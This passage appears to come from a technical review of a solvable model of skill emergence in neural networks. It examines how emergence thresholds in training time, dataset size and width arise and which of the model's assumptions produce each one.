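All of these experiments on training time used some form of gradient descent in which a skill's frequency directly sets how fast it is learned. Many networks are instead trained with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to how large its gradient has recently been. In their 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues reproduced the original plot but did not repeat the experiment with other optimisers.

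In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. Under the frequency rule, the rare task should take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network's performance on it began to improve rapidly just after the network finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

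The effect also appeared in a toy model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in parameter space. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the time to learn the second skill grew roughly in proportion to $1/p_2$. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same small amount and uses the slope only to decide whether to increase or decrease it. With this method, the second skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the first, however rare the second skill was. Adam's results were in between.

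The reason is that a common skill produces much larger slopes than a rare one, so under sign descent it determines the direction in which nearly every shared parameter moves. The model makes almost no progress on the rare skill until the common one is nearly complete and its slopes have shrunk. After that, the model learns the rare skill at full speed, because the size of that skill's slopes no longer matters.

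This is hard to reconcile with the solvable model, where every skill has its own pair of parameters and skills don't compete for them. If we trained that model with sign descent, both parameters of every skill would grow by the same amount at each step, and all five skills would reach their targets together. Adam would have nearly the same effect, since it largely cancels any constant factor in the slopes, including the frequency. Liu and colleagues saw this in a simple example with four losses of very different weights. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each loss depended on its own parameter, but the losses fell one after another when the parameters were mixed.

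The order in which a real network learns skills under Adam must therefore depend at least partly on competition for shared parameters, which the solvable model leaves out. The toy model's second skill also rises only after a delay, even though the toy model has no product of parameters. So a delayed rise in a network trained with Adam does not by itself indicate the mechanism that Nam and colleagues propose.

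Liu and colleagues then trained networks on 500 parity tasks with several settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the total loss generally fell faster with training steps than it would if learning times grew as $1/p_k$, but more slowly than a strict domino sequence would allow, so the frequency rule seems to describe one end of a range.

How much the choice of optimiser matters also depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) compares gradient descent with sign descent on a simple model that predicts the next word from the current one. Word frequencies in natural text fall roughly as $1/k$, which is hard for gradient descent because most examples involve rare words. When the frequencies fall as $1/k^2$, gradient descent works well for any vocabulary size. The five-skill experiment is between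 these two cases, with frequencies proportional to $1/k^{1.6}$.

### Other losses and other tasks

Nam and colleagues used squared error as their loss because it makes the equations solvable. Language models and most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. Separate, sudden drops in loss do not depend on this choice. Minniti and colleagues measured cross-entropy in the experiment with 64 parity tasks described earlier, and the loss on each task still fell suddenly at a different time.

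The network learned the tasks in a less regular order than the solvable model predicts. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and the time at which the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned every task strictly in order of frequency. Some disorder is unsurprising with so many tasks, because tasks next to each other in the ranking are almost equally common, and small differences in the random starting weights could swap their order. The solvable model has no such randomness, so it should predict the broad order more reliably than the order of neighbouring rare skills.

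Some mathematical support also comes from nonlinear networks trained with squared error. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network with many neurons of different importance. It derives a sharp transition time for each neuron the learner must recover, even though the learner is not given those neurons in advance.

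The frequency rule alone can't predict when skills appear if the tasks differ in difficulty. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports emergence times for a task in which a network has to use pairs of items from earlier in the same input. The time to reach 5% accuracy followed a power law in the number of pairs, with an exponent of 2.25, and another in the number of distinct items, with an exponent of 0.79. With twice as many pairs, the ability would take almost five times as long to appear. A model calibrated on short inputs would miss this delay unless someone fitted a new constant for each length.

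When one task builds on another, even the broad order in which skills appear can change. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to its "parent". When the child was 1.1 times as frequent as the parent, the network learned the rarer parent first. When the child was five times as frequent, the network learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a way to the answer that bypassed the parent. Frequency still affected the order, but so did the help that one skill gives another, and the solvable model has no term for that help.

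## Does the model explain thresholds in dataset size?

In the training-time experiments, every batch contained new examples. A network trained for a very long time on a fixed set of $D$ examples may instead see only a few examples of the rarer skills. In the five-task problem, a set of 1,000 examples contains about 593 of skill 1 but only 45 of skill 5. How many examples of a skill does a network need before it can solve new ones?

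### One example is enough for the basic model

When data is limited, the only change to the S-shaped curve of Nam and colleagues is that $d_k/D$, the share of skill $k$ in the training set, replaces the frequency $p_k$. Here $d_k$ is the number of examples of skill $k$, and $D$ is the total number of examples.

The strength stays at its starting value if $d_k$ is zero and eventually reaches $S$ if $d_k$ is one or more. A single example is enough because the skill function is built into the model, though training can be slow. With $S = 5$, a learning rate of 0.05 and $S/R(0) = 10^4$, the strength of a skill with one example in a set of 1,000 takes about 18,400 steps to reach half of $S$.

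Skill 5 has a 50% chance of appearing in 15 random examples and a 95% chance of appearing in 65. Averaged over random training sets of $D$ examples, its final strength is very nearly $S\left(1 - (1-p_5)^D\right)$, which increases most with the first example. The basic model's average skill strength therefore doesn't stay flat before rising, and the model needs unrealistically little data. A real network needs more because it has to learn which three of the 32 skill bits matter, and one example rules out only about half of the 4,960 possible triples.

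### Splitting each skill into pieces

To give the model a realistic threshold, Nam and colleagues replaced each skill function with $D_c$ smaller pieces, $e_{k,1}$ to $e_{k,D_c}$. The extended model's output on task $k$ is

$$f(x) = a_k \sum_{l=1}^{D_c} B_{k,l}\,e_{k,l}(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad g_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_c}} \sum_{l=1}^{D_c} e_{k,l}$$

The pieces are zero on every task except $k$. On task $k$, they are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a mean square of 1. The model has the full skill when every product $a_k B_{k,l}$ equals $S/\sqrt{D_c}$.

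Each example of the skill supplies one equation that the $D_c$ products must satisfy. With fewer than $D_c$ examples, infinitely many sets of products fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from small starting weights ends at the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, because the examples only ever push the weights in $d_k$ different directions. This solution gives the right answer on the training examples but is partly wrong on other inputs of the same task. Once there are $D_c$ independent equations, the only remaining solution is the skill itself. (A linear model with the same pieces would end at the same solution.)

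Small starting weights matter here for a different reason than they do for the S-shaped curve. Training does not change the weights in directions that no example covers, so large random starting values there would stay in the finished model as errors. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, similarly concluded that large starting weights increase a deep linear network's error on new examples when data are limited.

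For the strength at the end of training, Nam and colleagues give the formula

$$\frac{R_k}{S} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{d_k}{D_c}} \quad \text{for } d_k < D_c$$

and $R_k/S = 1$ for $d_k \ge D_c$.

### The five-skill experiment

Nam and colleagues tested this on the same two-layer network. They trained it for 500,000 steps on a fixed dataset, in batches of 2,000, and measured the strength of each skill at the end. They halved the learning rate every 50,000 steps, so the run amounts to about 100,000 steps at the initial rate, more than three times the length of the runs in the training-time experiment.

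As before, they calibrated the model on a network with only one skill to learn. The value $D_c = 800$ fitted that network approximately, and they then used it for all five skills. The model should complete each skill once the dataset contains 800 examples of it, which gives these sizes:

| Skill | Frequency | Dataset size with 800 examples of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 4,090 |
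| 3 | 0.102 | 7,830 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 17,700 |

The number of examples varies only slightly by chance. A random set of 17,700 contains 800 examples of skill 5, give or take 28.

The network's results roughly followed the predicted curves for all five skills. This is good evidence that learning a skill depends mainly on the number of examples of that skill, and that thousands of examples of common skills neither make up for missing examples of a rare one nor interfere much with learning it. As with training time, though, we can't infer from the spacing how the network learns, because any method whose success on a skill depended only on $d_k$ would produce the same spacing.

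The model predicts neither the measured threshold of 800 examples nor the slowdown in the training-time experiment. A program that checked all 4,960 triples against the data would almost always find the right one within 20 examples. The threshold is forty times that, so it reflects the network and its training more than the task.

### An apparent error in the formula

The formula for partly learned skills appears to be wrong. In their proof, Nam and colleagues first find the average loss on the skill, $\frac{1}{2}S^2(1 - d_k/D_c)$, and then convert it into a strength using $\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{1}{2}(S - R_k)^2$. That relation holds in the basic model, where the output is always a multiple of the skill function, but the extended model's output can be right on some inputs of a task and wrong on others.

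A case with two pieces shows the difference. Let one piece equal $\sqrt{2}\,g_k$ on half of the task's inputs and 0 on the rest, and let the other equal 0 on the first half and $\sqrt{2}\,g_k$ on the rest. These pieces meet all the conditions above. After one example, the model is exactly right on one half of the inputs and outputs 0 on the other. Its skill strength is therefore $0.5\,S$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{4}S^2$. A basic model with the same loss would give outputs with the right sign everywhere but only 29% of the right size. The published formula gives this strength, 0.29, for $d_k/D_c = 0.5$.

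For the general case we need the exact relation between loss and strength, which appears earlier in the same paper:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S^2 + \mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2 S R_k\right)$$

The minimum-norm solution is the projection of the full skill onto the directions that the examples cover. For any such projection, the average squared output $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ equals $S R_k$, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}S(S - R_k)$. Setting this equal to $\frac{1}{2}S^2(1 - d_k/D_c)$ gives, on average,

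$$\frac{R_k}{S} = \frac{d_k}{D_c}$$

The strength then grows in a straight line. With $D_c = 800$, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Examples of the skill | Published formula | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 760 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nam and colleagues still had the square-root formula in their revision of October 2024, which lists the paper as accepted at the NeurIPS conference.

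Completing the skill at exactly $D_c$ examples also requires every example to supply an independent equation, which the listed conditions do not guarantee. In the two-piece case, the second example might fall in the same half as the first, and then the model learns nothing new from it. With 800 pieces of this kind, 800 random examples would on average cover only 63% of them.

The correction changes the shape of each curve but not the predicted spacing between skills, because the new formula also depends only on $d_k$. Nam and colleagues report that when a skill has far fewer than $D_c$ examples, the real network changes more abruptly than their curve. For small $d_k$, the corrected strength is about twice the published one, so the model starts to improve even further ahead of the network.

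Choosing a new constant would not fix this. The published curve crosses the halfway mark at 600 examples, and a straight line would need $D_c = 1{,}200$ to cross it at the same point. The line would then reach 5% at 60 examples instead of 78, and 100% only at 1,200. A straight line has no flat stretch, and it looks like a jump only on a logarithmic axis, where the last tenfold increase in data takes the skill from 10% to 100%. So the extended model gives roughly the right amount of data for completing each skill, but it doesn't explain why the skill improves so little before that.

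### Why might a few examples teach the network almost nothing?

Nam and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their model keeps skills strictly separate, so even a handful of examples of a skill improves it. In a real network, all skills share the same weights, and the network may treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the data for the common ones. It could then memorise the answers to those examples with little effect on its other behaviour, which is known as benign overfitting, and it would need more examples to learn the rare skill properly.

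They did not test this speculation. One could check it by looking at the start of the curve for the network that had only one skill to learn. That dataset has no common skills, so if the curve is just as abrupt, something else must explain the abruptness. The speculation also implies that rare skills should need somewhat more than 800 examples each, which a larger experiment with many rare skills could measure.

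### Signals that noise hides completely

Deep linear networks have a data threshold with a truly flat stretch before it. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) derives this threshold for training data whose outputs follow a linear rule plus random noise. The rule is made up of a few modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. The network can only learn the modes of the noisy data, which may differ from those of the rule.

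Pure noise has modes too, since random errors always correlate with some input pattern by chance. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, at most 1, and let there be as many examples as inputs. If we measure strengths in units of the noise level, the noise modes have strengths between $1 - \sqrt{\mathcal{A}}$ and $1 + \sqrt{\mathcal{A}}$. A true mode of strength $s$ stands out from them only if

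$$s > \mathcal{A}^{1/4}$$

With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.84. A true mode of strength 0.8 falls below the threshold and leaves no usable trace in the training data. The strongest mode in the data is then a noise mode of strength 1.71, whose patterns are unrelated to the true ones.

Above the threshold, the true mode appears in the data with an exaggerated strength and somewhat distorted patterns. For a rule with a single mode, the lowest test error that the network can reach, after simplifying the formulas of Lampinen and Ganguli, is

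$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{(s^4 - \mathcal{A})^2}{s^4\,(s^2 + \mathcal{A})(s^2 + 1)}$$

An error of 1 is what a network would get by always outputting zero. For 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the formulas give these values:

| True strength | Strength in the training data | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 or less | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.99 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.16 |

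Training reaches these errors only if it stops at the right moment, and below the threshold no stopping time helps. The network learns strong modes first, along the usual S-shaped curves, so above the threshold there is a period when it has learned the true mode but little of the noise. If training continues to the end, the network also fits all the noise, and for a true mode of strength 3 the test error rises from 0.16 to about 5.6, far worse than always outputting zero.

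The formulas are exact only for very large networks, but in simulations with 100 inputs and 50 outputs the lowest test errors matched them closely. Networks with random starting weights learned slightly later than predicted because they first had to align with the modes. This delay was longer in deeper networks.

To turn this into a threshold in dataset size, we can vary the number of examples, $P$. Lampinen and Ganguli did this for networks with equally many inputs and outputs, $N_1$ of each, so that $\mathcal{A} = 1$. As long as $P$ is at least $N_1$, the lowest test error depends only on $s\sqrt{P/N_1}$. More data therefore has the same effect as a stronger signal, and the condition $s > 1$ becomes

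$$P > \frac{N_1}{s^2}$$

With 100 inputs, a mode of strength 0.5 needs more than 400 examples before the network can learn anything about it, and a mode of strength 0.25 needs more than 1,600. This kind of emergence starts sharply, but the error then falls gradually. For the mode of strength 0.5, the error is 1 at 400 examples, 0.75 at 800 and 0.44 at 1,600.

### Can noise explain the parity result?

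The formula does not apply directly to the parity experiment, because the answers contain no random errors and the raw bits have no linear modes to learn. But a small dataset contains chance correlations between the answers and irrelevant bits, and these could hide the relevant bits much as noise hides a weak mode. This would fit the observation that the network improves more abruptly than the extended model.

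We can't use the spacing between skills to determine which mechanism is at work. Suppose an input feature is +1 or −1 in a share $p$ of the examples and 0 in the rest, and always has the same effect on the output when present. The theory assumes inputs of equal variance, and rescaling the feature to meet that assumption makes its strength $s$ proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. The required number of examples, $N_1/s^2$, is then proportional to $1/p$, as in the extended model.

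Lampinen and Ganguli also trained nonlinear networks with one and three hidden layers on data generated by the same kind of linear rule. Like the linear networks, these improved in stages and later overfitted, but they began to overfit earlier, probably because they could fit noise by reusing modes they had already learned. The resemblance is encouraging, but a linear rule is much easier to find than a parity.

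### When one task lowers another's threshold

Extra examples of one skill never help with another in the model of Nam and colleagues, but they can in deep linear networks. Lampinen and Ganguli trained one network on two tasks with the same inputs but separate outputs. They found that a task too weak to learn on its own could become learnable alongside a task that relied on similar input patterns.

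For example, suppose two tasks have 100 inputs and 50 outputs each, and both are exactly at the threshold strength of 0.84. If they use the same input pattern, their strengths combine to $0.84 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.19$. This exceeds the joint network's threshold, which is 1 because it has 100 outputs, so the shared pattern now stands out from the noise. The outputs can be completely different, since only the input patterns have to match. Lampinen and Ganguli saw a similar benefit in nonlinear networks.

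Adding a second task can also do harm. If the first task is already strong enough to learn well, a second task with a poorly matched input pattern raises its error, because the network learns what the tasks have in common at the expense of what distinguishes them. The parity experiment was unlikely to reveal such effects, because its five tasks share no relevant bits. In language, where tasks overlap heavily, the amount of data needed for one ability may depend a great deal on the rest of the training set.

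In a later paper, *Understanding Inverse Scaling and Emergence in Multitask Representation Learning*, Ildiz, Zhao and Oymak (2024) also found that tasks affect one another when a network learns them through a shared representation. They describe a competition in which some tasks emerge faster than others, depending on how strongly the inputs vary in the directions that each task involves. They argue that this competition could even make accuracy on some tasks fall as the model grows. The solvable model could not reproduce this decline, because its skills don't compete for parameters.

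## Does the model explain thresholds in parameter count?

With unlimited time and data, only a network's size can keep it from learning a skill. In the basic model of Nam and colleagues, size means the number $N$ of skill functions in the sum, which are always the $N$ most frequent ones. The model therefore lacks skill 3 entirely at $N = 2$ but learns it fully at $N = 3$. This threshold is assumed, since its position and the order of the skills both follow from the decision to supply the functions one at a time, starting with the most frequent.

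### Four neurons per skill

A single hidden neuron cannot compute a parity, so Nam and colleagues again split each skill function into equal, uncorrelated pieces, this time $N_c$ of them. $N$ now counts pieces, and the model receives all the pieces of skill 1 before any piece of skill 2, and so on. If it has $r$ of the $N_c$ pieces of a skill, training brings that skill to

$$\frac{R_k}{S} = \frac{r}{N_c}$$

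Nam and colleagues calculate this strength directly as a correlation instead of converting it from a loss, so the apparent error in their data formula does not recur here.

Each hidden neuron of the real network counts as one piece, although it has 37 incoming weights in the five-task problem. Fitting the model to networks trained on a single skill gave $N_c = 4$. This value is easier to understand than the 800 examples in the data experiment because it is close to what the task requires. The small hand-built network described earlier computed three-bit parity exactly with three neurons and a constant.

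With $N_c = 4$, the five skills are complete at widths of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. These predicted thresholds are evenly spaced, unlike those for time and data. Skill 5 needs 13 times as many steps or examples as skill 1, but only five times as many neurons. Frequency affects only the order in which skills are learned as width grows, so making the rare skills ten times rarer would delay them greatly during training without changing the width they need. Repeating the experiment with a steeper power law would test this.

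A skill's strength stays at zero in narrow models because more frequent skills take up all the pieces. The product of parameters doesn't cause this, since a linear model with the same pieces has the same thresholds. If a model had only one skill to learn, that skill's strength would rise in a straight line from the first piece.

Real neurons probably give a steeper rise, because they depend on one another more than the pieces do. In the hand-built network, the most useful neuron alone reaches only 1/7 of full strength, even with the best possible constant. The best pair reaches 5/8, and all three together reach full strength.

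### Ten runs at width 10

For a network with ten hidden neurons, the model predicts strengths of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Skills 1 and 2 take four neurons each, and skill 3 gets the remaining two.

Nam and colleagues trained the narrow networks with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent to help them escape nearly flat saddle points. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows near a saddle point and can look finished when it isn't.

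The results varied a great deal between runs, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They list the strengths from ten runs at width 10. Skill 1 reached 0.98 in every run, and the next two skills came out as follows:

| Run | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 (sic) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
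| 6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The 4.5 cannot be right as a fraction of the target. It may be a strength that the researchers forgot to divide by $S = 5$. Dividing would give 0.9.

Most runs resemble the prediction, with two skills nearly complete and a third partly learned. But skill 3 exceeds its predicted strength in all nine runs that learned it, with an average of 0.73. Perhaps some networks learned skills 1 and 2 with fewer than eight neurons. If every skill needed only three neurons, the model would predict strengths of 1, 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, and the measured values lie between the two predictions. Counting the neurons that respond to each task's control bit would show whether some networks did use fewer.

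Two runs did not learn the skills in order of frequency. Run 2 missed skill 3 and learned the rarer skill 4 to a strength of 0.78. It still learned two skills and part of a third, so it fits the claim that width limits how many skills a network can hold, but not the claim that frequency decides which ones. Learning skill 3 to the same strength instead would have lowered the total loss by only about 0.37 more, which is about 3% of an untrained network's loss. Run 7 is harder to explain, because it failed to learn skill 2, which accounts for a fifth of the untrained network's loss.

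Such runs make the averages misleading. Leaving out run 1, eight of the remaining nine runs had finished learning skill 2 and the other had hardly begun, but the mean strength of 0.85 could be misread as the skill being 85% learned at this width. The results probably vary more between runs than in the experiments on time and data because those used 1,000 hidden neurons. With that many, each skill is likely to have some neurons that start in a useful position, whereas a network with ten depends much more on its random starting weights.

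### Why a narrow linear network keeps the strongest modes

In a deep linear network, the order of the skills can be derived rather than assumed. If the hidden layer has $N$ units, everything the network computes passes through $N$ numbers, so its overall matrix has rank at most $N$ and can contain at most $N$ modes. For whitened inputs and squared error, the Eckart–Young theorem shows that the best such matrix keeps the $N$ modes with the largest singular values.

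The earlier example had one mode of strength 4, linking the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs, and one of strength 2, linking their differences. A network that has learned neither mode has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(4^2 + 2^2) = 10$. With one hidden unit, it can reduce the loss to 2 by learning the sum, or to 8 by learning the difference. It needs two hidden units to learn both.

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a two-layer linear network has no local minima worse than the best solution, and that every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle. Gradient descent from small random weights should therefore eventually find the better solution, but it may take a long time. If the single unit has learned the difference, any slight connection to the sum grows at a rate proportional to the gap between their strengths, $4 - 2 = 2$. If the strengths were 4 and 3.9, the gap would be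 0.1 and escaping the saddle would take 20 times as long. Neighbouring rare skills have similar strengths, so a network could easily still have the wrong one when training stops.

The aligned starting weights that made the S-shaped curves solvable are an exception. If the unit starts with no connection to the sum, training cannot create one, and the network keeps the weaker mode permanently. Assuming aligned weights can therefore give the wrong answer about width, even though it causes little error in calculated learning times.

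This derivation does not carry over directly to the parity experiment, because the parity network has only one output. If a linear network received the five skill functions as inputs, a single hidden unit could add them up, and the network would have all five skills at width 1. The rank limit produces a separate threshold for each skill only if the skills need different outputs. In the parity network, the limit comes from how many neurons it takes to build each skill function from raw bits, and nobody has derived the order in which a narrow network would learn them.

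### Many tasks that share one representation

Ildiz and colleagues work out the rank limit for a network with many tasks. All tasks receive the same $d$ inputs, which a shared linear layer compresses into $N$ features. Each task has its own output weights on those features. The tasks belong to families, and each family has its own typical directions, which are the combinations of inputs that its answers depend on.

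Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that every task has unlimited examples, and that the families depend on the same set of perpendicular directions to different degrees. Let $\lambda_{i,k}$ be how strongly family $k$ depends on direction $i$, and let $\pi_k$ be the family's share of the tasks. The theorem says that the best shared layer keeps the $N$ directions with the largest weighted totals $\sum_k \pi_k \lambda_{i,k}$. If we number the directions in that order, the error on family $k$ is

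$$E_k(N) = \sigma_k^2 + \sum_{i=N+1}^{d} \lambda_{i,k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise in the answers, which no network can predict.

One of their examples has 120 inputs and three families. The first depends on 60 directions with strength 1, the second on another 30 with strength 0.9, and the third on the last 30 with strength 0.6. If the families are equally common and there is no noise, the second family's error stays at 27 until the network has 60 features, then falls linearly to zero at 90. The third family's error stays at 18 until 90 features, then falls linearly to zero at 120. Nam and colleagues get the same curves by filling in the pieces skill by skill, but here the curves follow from minimising the average error. They depend on the strengths, though. If each family had a few strong directions and many weak ones, the network would use its first features for the strong directions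 of every family, and all the families would improve together.

Thresholds in this theory can be arbitrarily sharp, because a family that depends on a single direction goes from no skill to full skill when the network gains one feature. Ildiz and colleagues prove that suitable tasks can produce almost any set of error curves, as long as no family's error rises with width and each added feature lowers the weighted average error by no more than the one before. Such a flexible theory predicts little until someone measures the strengths in real data.

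The error on a family can rise with width when each task has fewer examples than the network has features. Many sets of output weights then fit the examples perfectly, and Ildiz and colleagues assume that the network ends up with the smallest weights. As in the data experiment, this solution recovers only part of the rule. If all features had equal weight, six examples would recover on average 6/10 of a rule based on ten features. With ten irrelevant features added, the same examples would recover only 6/20. The best shared layer gives the features of weaker families less weight, which reduces this harm but does not always remove it. In one case Ildiz and colleagues analyse, the first family uses every direction except the last, each with strength 1, and the second family uses only the last. If the second family's strength is between 0.5 and 1, adding its direction raises the first family's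 error but not the average error.

They checked this by training a shared linear layer with MAML, a method that prepares a representation for quick adaptation to each new task. The test used two families of ten directions each, with strengths 1 and 0.6, and six examples per task. Error on one family rose with width, and the curves closely matched the theory. The trained model was also linear, so the match shows that gradient-based training can find the predicted solution but doesn't show that nonlinear networks behave this way.

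Large models do sometimes get worse at a task as they grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 image-and-text tasks on which it occurred in at least three of four model families. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), performance on six of eleven language tasks with inverse scaling recovered in the largest models. The theory also allows for such recoveries, since Ildiz and colleagues construct families whose error rises and falls several times. However, adding one worked example to the prompt made the scaling curve flat or U-shaped on all the inverse-scaling tasks in the 2022 paper. Competition for width during training would not obviously predict that, and some of the models may have been doing a different task from the one intended.

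### When features share neurons

These thresholds all depend on the assumption that $N$ neurons hold at most $N$ features. A nonlinear network can get around this limit. For example, three features can share two hidden units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. When one feature is 1 and the others are 0, its own output is 1 and the other two outputs are $-\frac{1}{2}$, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore reproduces all three features exactly, as long as only one is on at a time. Researchers call this overlap superposition. In such a network, extra width may reduce the interference between existing features instead of making room for a new one, so a skill could improve gradually with width.

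Two parity tasks would interfere with each other if they shared a neuron, even though only one task is active on any input. The neuron would have to respond to the hidden bits of both tasks, so on each task the other's three bits would disturb it at random.

A small network may not learn a rare skill in training even when it could represent it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture of linear regression tasks with a shared layer like that of Ildiz and colleagues. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its strength within that task, and the best layer of width $N$ again keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

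The analysis gives a critical width for each rare feature. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, while a rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature of strength 1. The common features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 uses all its capacity on the common task. A network of width 5 also learns the rare task completely, because the rare feature has a higher utility than the common task's fifth feature.

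Huang and colleagues also studied what happens below the critical width. They withheld a rare task for up to about 1,280 steps at a time, then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch but lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it with the next batch, because they can learn the common tasks almost completely. The slopes for the common tasks then become small and no longer overwrite what the network has learned of the rare one.

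So a rare skill can be absent from a narrow network because training keeps erasing it. The solvable model has no such process, since each skill has its own parameters and a skill function is either present or missing. If competition is the cause, a network that is too narrow should learn the rare skill briefly and then lose it when trained on the mixture, whereas on the four-neuron account it should never show any trace of the skill. Training a narrow network on the rare task alone would not separate the two accounts, because on either one it could learn the task at a width where it failed on the mixture, if it has enough neurons for the skill.

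The theory of Huang and colleagues still uses linear layers, so it doesn't cover superposition. They also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text with new tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and they showed less interference between the slopes of different tasks. These results support the idea of competition in networks that are free to share neurons, but they don't show whether a skill in such networks appears suddenly at a particular width or improves gradually as interference declines.

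## Which part of the model produces each threshold?

The solvable model assumes that each skill's strength is a product of two parameters, and that the skill functions, or the pieces that make them up, are there from the start. It also assumes that skills don't interfere with each other, that their frequencies follow a power law, and that a model of limited size receives its pieces in order of frequency. Together these assumptions produce thresholds in training time, dataset size and parameter count, but each threshold may need only some of them. We can find out which by removing the assumptions one at a time.

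### Removing the product

Nam and colleagues removed the product in an appendix. They gave each skill a single weight, as in the linear model described earlier, and split the skill functions into the same pieces for data and size. With the recalculated data formula, the curves for a skill's strength compare as follows:

| What limits learning | Product of two parameters | Single weight |
|---|---|---|
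| Training time | Flat, then steep, then flat again | Steepest at the first step, then ever slower |
| Dataset size | Straight rise, complete at 800 examples of the skill | The same |
| Hidden units | Zero until the more frequent skills are complete, then a straight rise over four units | The same |

The product affects the time curve because it changes the path that training takes. The other two rows describe models at the end of training, when the path no longer matters. On a fixed dataset, both models end at the same solution, and neither can use pieces it doesn't have. The power laws for the total loss also hold without the product, because they depend on how frequency enters each skill's curve rather than on the curve's exact shape.

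The S-shaped learning curve explains the threshold in training time. The thresholds in data and model size come from the choice of basis functions, meaning how many pieces make up a skill and which pieces the model receives.

Some of the same researchers later gave the product a larger role. In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe emergence as an outcome of S-shaped growth and present the plots for all three resources as evidence. But the earlier appendix suggests that only the plot for time depends on that growth.

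They do suggest an indirect role for the product. They argue that layers and power-law frequencies together cause a real network to learn in stages, so that limited resources go to the most frequent skills. This would justify building the skill functions into the model and supplying them in order. But the solvable model can't test this claim about real networks, because it assumes the result. One test would be to repeat the data and width experiments with larger or less balanced starting weights and see whether the thresholds keep their order. The result might be hard to interpret, since such a network could also be worse at finding the relevant bits.

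### Removing the other assumptions

Without the power law, all five skills would be equally frequent. They would appear at the same training step and be complete at the same dataset size, 4,000 examples, so the plots for training time and dataset size would each show one jump instead of five. The width thresholds would still be four hidden units apart, but nothing would determine which skill came first.

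The thresholds in width depend on the imposed order. Five skills with four pieces each make 20 in total. If a model of width 10 received ten of these pieces at random, every skill would reach half its full strength on average. As the width grew, the averages for all five skills would rise together in a straight line, with no thresholds.

A constant fitted to one skill can predict when the network learns the other four because the skills are learned independently. Otherwise, the timing of each skill would depend on what else the network was learning, as in the experiments with Adam.

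### One fitted constant or three?

Nam and colleagues write in their abstract that they capture emergence in time, data and model size "using a single fit parameter". They fitted a separate constant for each: a slowdown of 22 for time, 800 examples for data and four hidden units for size. The phrase is fair if it means one constant per plot, and each constant predicts five curves, so the model needs little fitting. But a reader of the abstract could easily conclude, wrongly, that one number links the three resources.

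The constants also come from incompatible versions of the model. The data version has 800 pieces per skill and the size version has four. If each skill needed 800 hidden units, a network with 1,000 units would have room for only one complete skill, but the network of that width learned all five. If a skill had only four pieces in the data version, four examples could be enough to learn it. So a "piece" means something different in each version, and no combined version predicts what happens when time, data and size are all limited at once.

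### Could the other thresholds be thresholds in time?

Outside controlled experiments, however, training time, data and model size rarely vary separately. If a network sees each example only once, the number of examples it has seen is the batch size times the number of steps. A delay in time is then also a delay in data, so the product can explain both.

This is correct for single-pass training, but the resulting threshold is much higher than the one in the data experiment. In the earlier worked example for the extended model, skill 5 reaches half its target at step 8,980. With 4,000 new examples per step, the network has seen about 36 million examples by then, including 1.6 million of skill 5. When Nam and colleagues let the network reuse its examples, about 800 of each skill were enough.

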